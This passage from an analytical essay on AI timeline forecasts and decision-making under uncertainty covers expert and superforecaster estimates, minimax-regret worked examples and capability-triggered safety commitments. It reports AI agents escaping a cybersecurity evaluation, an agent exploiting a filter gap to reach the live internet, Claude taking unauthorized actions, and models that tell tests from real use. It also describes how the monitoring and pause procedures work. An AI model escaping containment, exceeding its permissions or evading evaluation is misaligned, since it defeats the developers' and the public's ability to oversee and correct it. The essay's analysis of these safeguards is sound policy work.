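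| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | As above | Median 2050 |

Other estimates fall in between. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted on September 4 that the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Metaculus was February 2033. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a model that gives a median date of 2036 for "transformative AI". The model's default inputs simply extend past trends, and its developers do not present the result as their considered view.

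The panel's dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. On that condition, the chance of AGI was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The full gap is therefore nearer 30 years than 23. Even so, a forecast of 20% by 2039 does not rule out AGI arriving soon.

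Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The panel's milestone requires AI to outperform humans on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be on sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's research milestone requires none of this. The group's other milestone is much closer to the panel's, though its skill requirement is stricter, since AI has to beat the top experts. In the group's forecasts, the chance of reaching that milestone hits 50% around the end of 2027 or somewhat later. By the group's reckoning, then, the broader definition adds perhaps a year, and the panel's conditions on price and availability might add a few more.

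Wording may have affected the panel much more. When AI Impacts asked researchers about "occupations" instead of "tasks", their median date moved by 69 years, so wording alone could in principle explain a gap of 23 years. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" in use by 2023. In an extreme example from Narayanan and Kapoor, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The two sceptics agreed, because the question only required AI to do well in graduate exams.

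The polling date explains less of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, before the summer's and autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics and before METR's report, but the project already expected much faster progress than the panel did that spring. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His forecast for a superhuman AI researcher later moved by a year or two: in August he gave even odds of one before 2029, and by November he thought one likely in 2027.

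No one has asked the panel for new dates since, but its members tend to change their forecasts slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. They might revise their views faster after a year like 2026, but moving from 2050 to 2030 would be an unusually large change.

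Definitions hardly matter for one of the same survey's questions, which asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, or about 17 months at the slow historical rate of one every seven months, which gives September 2027. The median expert said 2030, which implies at least 18 months per doubling, so the experts either expected a sharp slowdown or did not think in doublings. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

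The median superforecaster said 2028 for the eight-hour tasks, which is close to the trend, but 2047 for AGI. Superforecasters expect almost two decades to pass between AI that can do a day's programming and AI that can do nearly all professional work, while the AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to close most of that gap very quickly. They seem to disagree mainly about how long this will take, which also determines how much the definitions matter. If automated research soon leads to everything else, the choice of milestone makes little difference.

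Organisational bottlenecks poorly explain the panel's late date. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. This is a good reason to expect a long wait between a new drug and its approval, or between a capable AI lawyer and its use in court. But the panel's question is about what a system on the market can do, and a system could already be able to do the work of an occupation that hardly uses it. A late date has to be based on doubts about the capabilities themselves, such as those raised by the poor results so far on open-ended tasks.

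The AI Futures Project also assumes no deliberate slowdown, whereas the panel's experts could allow for one. Roughly, the polling date might account for one or two of the 23 years, the definitions and the slowdown assumption for perhaps five, and real disagreement for 15 or more. The five-year estimate is the least certain because wording strongly affects how people respond.

### Where the arguments succeed and where they fail

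How far ahead anyone can forecast depends partly on the subject. Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the idea of superforecasters, wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious and the odd lucky hit. In his earlier data, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. Sempere contrasts this with a 2023 study in which experts forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead and got a Brier score of 0.07, where zero is perfect. That score doesn't by itself show skill, because if the events happened 8% of the time, someone who answered 8% to every question would also have scored about 0.07.

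For AI, all four arguments are weak over the next year or two when applied to things people already measure, such as benchmark scores, time horizons or spending on chips. Forecasters can expect discoveries without having to name them, they have past records to compare, and most reasonable models give fairly similar forecasts over so short a period. These forecasts have still been wrong, mostly because they were too low. Cotra's looked too cautious within two months. But people found those errors quickly and could correct for them, which is a good reason to keep forecasting.

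Over three to fifteen years, forecasts' dependence on models becomes the main problem. It rules out a single date for AI that can do nearly all professional work, but not a wide range. Giving real weight to both 2028 and 2050 fairly reflects the evidence, and neither group of forecasters has supplied an argument that would justify dismissing either date.

Popper's argument is strongest against predictions of what a discovery will consist of, and for those it matters less how far ahead the forecast reaches. Nobody can say which cipher will fail next, or whether researchers will find a dependable way to control systems more capable than themselves. Forecasters can often handle political questions over weeks or months, but over several years it is sensible to give separate forecasts for a world that slows AI down and one that does not.

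Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can defend a 3% chance of extinction this century over a 0.4% chance, or the reverse, well enough for that number alone to justify a costly law. But their argument is not a reason to treat the risk as zero. Hickman thinks such forecasts are most useful for identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe, such as an AI-enabled attack that shuts down a power grid. A forecaster can estimate the probability that such an attack will happen by the end of 2028, and by January 2029 everyone will know whether it did.

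## Making decisions without a confident forecast

Someone who thinks AI that can do nearly all professional work could plausibly arrive in 2028 or in 2050 still has to decide what to do next year. Legislators have to vote on rules, and companies have to choose safeguards for models they are already training. They have to make these decisions despite deep uncertainty, because leaving things as they are also has consequences.

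### Acting early and acting late

The Collingridge dilemma, described in *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980), is that a technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but that is also when people know least about its effects: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018). Once the effects are clear, changing the technology is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this difficulty to groups that have formed around the technology and want it to continue.

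Generative models quickly become hard to control. Before training, a developer can easily drop a type of data from the training set. A year after release, thousands of businesses may depend on the model, and if its weights are public, nobody can recall them.

Instead of relying on better prediction, Collingridge wanted people to prefer decisions they can later reverse or correct, so that they can still control a technology after it matures.

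Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem for governments, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities grow fast, while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. As they put it in 2026, "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts".

This adds to Collingridge's version by recognizing that an early rule can itself become hard to change. The American executive order of 2023, for example, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer, so the rule would not have covered them if it had stayed in force. Waiting doesn't guarantee good evidence either. Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release testing has become less reliable because more models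 can distinguish tests from real use.

### A decision with an interval

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and fully prevents a harm that would cost $1 billion. Forecasters agree only that the probability of the harm is between 0.3% and 3%.

Without the precaution, the expected loss is between 3 (0.003 × 1,000) and 30 (0.03 × 1,000). The precaution is worth buying only if the probability is above 1%, and the forecasters can't say whether it is.

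Picking one number from inside the interval doesn't settle the matter, because the ordinary average of the two ends (1.65%) favours the precaution and their geometric mean (0.95%) doesn't.

Another approach is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret at a given probability is how much greater its average loss is than the best option's at that probability.

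| | Probability 0.3% | Probability 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with the precaution | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss without it | 3 | 30 |
| Regret of acting | 7 | 0 |
| Regret of not acting | 0 | 20 |

Acting has a greatest regret of 7 and not acting has one of 20, so the rule favours acting.

The rule is not entirely neutral, because in a choice like this one it always gives the same answer as the midpoint of the interval, which amounts to treating the probability as 1.65%. Its answer also depends only on the most extreme forecasts. If the upper end were 1.5% instead of 3%, the greatest regret of not acting would be 5, and the rule would favour doing nothing. People who want the precaution therefore have a reason to argue for a high upper end, and their opponents for a low one. But if both sides accept the other figures, they only have to settle whether a probability above 1.7% is credible,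 which is a much narrower argument.

### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is the benefits a precaution forgoes. If the precaution also delays a useful product and people lose 8 in benefits, its total cost rises from 10 to 18. The greatest regret is then 15 for acting and 12 for not acting, so not acting becomes the better choice. Precautions also rarely work perfectly. One that costs 10 and prevents only half of the harm has a greatest regret of 8.5, compared with 5 for doing nothing.

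The example also has a single decision-maker. In reality, an AI company pays for its own safeguards, while the public bears most of the harm from a disaster. A company that counts only its own losses will buy too little protection, even if it agrees with everyone else about the probabilities.

It also leaves out the option of waiting for evidence. Suppose a test that costs 1 will show whether the true probability is 0.3% or 3%, and the decision-maker will buy the precaution only if it is 3%. A tenth of the risk falls before the result arrives. If the probability is 3%, the expected loss is 1 for the test, 3 for the risk during the wait and 10 for the precaution. The total is 14, which is 4 more than acting at once. If the probability is 0.3%, the regret is the 1 spent on the test. Waiting therefore has a greatest regret of 4, compared with 7 for acting now.

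If half of the risk comes before the result arrives, the maximum regret of waiting rises to 16, and acting now is better. The two options are equal when a fifth of the risk comes before the result. The value of a plan to act on later evidence therefore depends on when that evidence arrives.

### Commitments triggered by a measured ability

AI companies have written plans of this kind into their safety policies, committing to put certain safeguards in place if a model shows a certain dangerous ability in tests. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework for managing such risks in 2025. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds, but could release one that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place.

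These commitments don't require anyone to agree on a forecast for 2028. In principle, outsiders can also repeat the test and check whether the company kept its word.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 is an example of a measured trigger. On August 7 the company decided that Astra might have a critical level of cybersecurity ability, and began to monitor all use of the model with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes further steps, taken partly in response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold.

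On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had started to act more than three weeks earlier, when it could say only that the model might meet the threshold.

A threshold that applies only at release gives no protection during the tests meant to show whether a model has crossed it. The July break-in exposed this weakness. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got out during an internal evaluation of their cybersecurity skills, for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards.

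### Commitments triggered by an expected ability

Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI progress applies whether the company observes the pace doubling or only expects it to, so the company can act on a forecast. A company that waits to measure the pace will find out late, because the research behind benchmark scores is months old by the time the scores show faster progress.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds two conditions. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but the company does not think it is close to having one.

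In a November 10 filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

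Anthropic had good reason not to rely on measurement alone. In its first filing, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. The August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version, which is too close to 2 for any measurement to decide whether the acceleration was below it.

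But an expectation is much harder to check than a measurement. The filing doesn't name the future models, the size of the acceleration or the date. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them from the published assessment. More generally, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most public information about AI and its risks has come from AI companies. A company can also use a private forecast to conclude that it hasn't crossed a threshold.

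The consequences of crossing this one are also unclear. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" in November. Its policy describes plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behavior by staff or AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

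In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic promised safeguards that would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. In the current version, it argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It concedes that this has not happened yet.

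Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met before it had to. The declaration would be more useful if the company had attached a probability and a date to its forecast. If it had given, for instance, an 80% chance of progress at double the old pace through November 2027, people could score the forecast a year later and judge how far to trust its next forecast.

### Resilience

No threshold covered what happened at OpenAI on September 20. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. It found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

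OpenAI could make that decision without a forecast because it had written a safety case, a structured argument for why the training was safe. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The incident proved the first assumption false. Because OpenAI had written down what had to stay true, it could stop when that changed, without having to predict how an agent might get out. A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

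OpenAI's pause was short. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and OpenAI itself judged when it was confident enough. It resumed on October 1, eleven days after the incident, having barred internet access for frontier training. Three weeks later, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, METR and the research group Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

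Resilience includes making society harder to hurt, as well as being able to notice trouble and stop. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's October proposals include giving defenders advanced AI and fixing old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded recovery. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup recovers faster whether an AI agent, a human criminal or a burst pipe destroyed them.

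In the earlier example, suppose a backup system costs 10 but saves 8 in ordinary breakdowns, for a net cost of 2. Even if it prevents only 70% of the harm from an AI attack, that is worth between 2.1 and 21. The backup is worth buying anywhere in that range, so the hospital can decide without agreeing on the probability of an attack.

Some protective measures are harder to justify without a forecast. A government with a limited budget needs at least a rough view of which danger is greater to choose between hospital backups and vaccine factories. OpenAI's case for urgency also depends on a forecast, because OpenAI describes the present as a brief period when defenders have an advantage. And being able to recover helps least with irreversible harms, such as a leaked secret or deaths in an epidemic.

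### Whether thresholds come too late

Critics of thresholds can point out that gathering good evidence takes a long time. The laboratory trial with novices ran in the summer of 2025 and its results came out in 2026, when developers already had better models. If safeguards also take months to build, a company that starts building them only when a model reaches the dangerous level will go those months without them.

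One reply is to set the threshold lower. If an ability doubles every d months and it takes s months to measure it and build the safeguards, the trigger should be at

2^(−s/d) × the dangerous level

If the work takes six months and the doubling time is seven months, the work has to start at 55% of the dangerous level to finish before that level is reached. If the doubling time is four months, it has to start at 35%. A company that isn't sure which rate applies can start at 35% and accept that this may be a few months early.

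Triggers based on measured abilities and those based on expected abilities differ less than they seem to, because setting any threshold with a safety margin requires forecasting how fast the ability will grow. But that forecast only has to cover the next few months, the period over which AI forecasts are most accurate.

A margin doesn't help if an ability appears suddenly, as some have. A model might go from 20% of the dangerous level to 150% in one training run. In that case, a company needs good containment during training and a way to stop quickly. After the July break-in, OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects suspicious activity. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An hour is fast for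 people, but the agents in the July break-in worked in large numbers and could do a lot in that time.

### What precaution costs

The opposite complaint is that precautions based on weak evidence do definite harm for an uncertain benefit. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security rules, and estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The public also loses when precautions delay useful work. Bengio and colleagues list healthcare, scientific research and education among the fields that already benefit from AI. If a precaution delays a medical discovery by a year, learning later that the danger was small won't help the people who died during the delay.

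That is a strong argument against broad, lasting restrictions based on thin evidence, but a weaker one against narrow restrictions that people can undo. OpenAI's September pause covered only its most capable models, and Anthropic later loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filters to reduce false alarms. Narrow, reversible measures like these are close to what Collingridge recommended. A company can restart a training run after two weeks, but it can't take back weights that strangers have downloaded, so weak evidence can justify a pause more easily than a release. Laws are harder to undo than company rules, which is a reason to give them an expiry date.

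Precautions can also protect some of AI's benefits. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. A hospital that loses patient data because an AI agent malfunctions may refuse to use AI for years, even for tasks where it would have been safe.

Competition makes all this harder, since a careful company may lose customers to a careless one. But companies seem able to withstand short pauses. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped some of its work after its own incidents, then resumed most of it under new safeguards. Neither company has stopped development altogether, so we can learn little from their experience about how much a year-long pause would hurt a company or whether rivals would join it.
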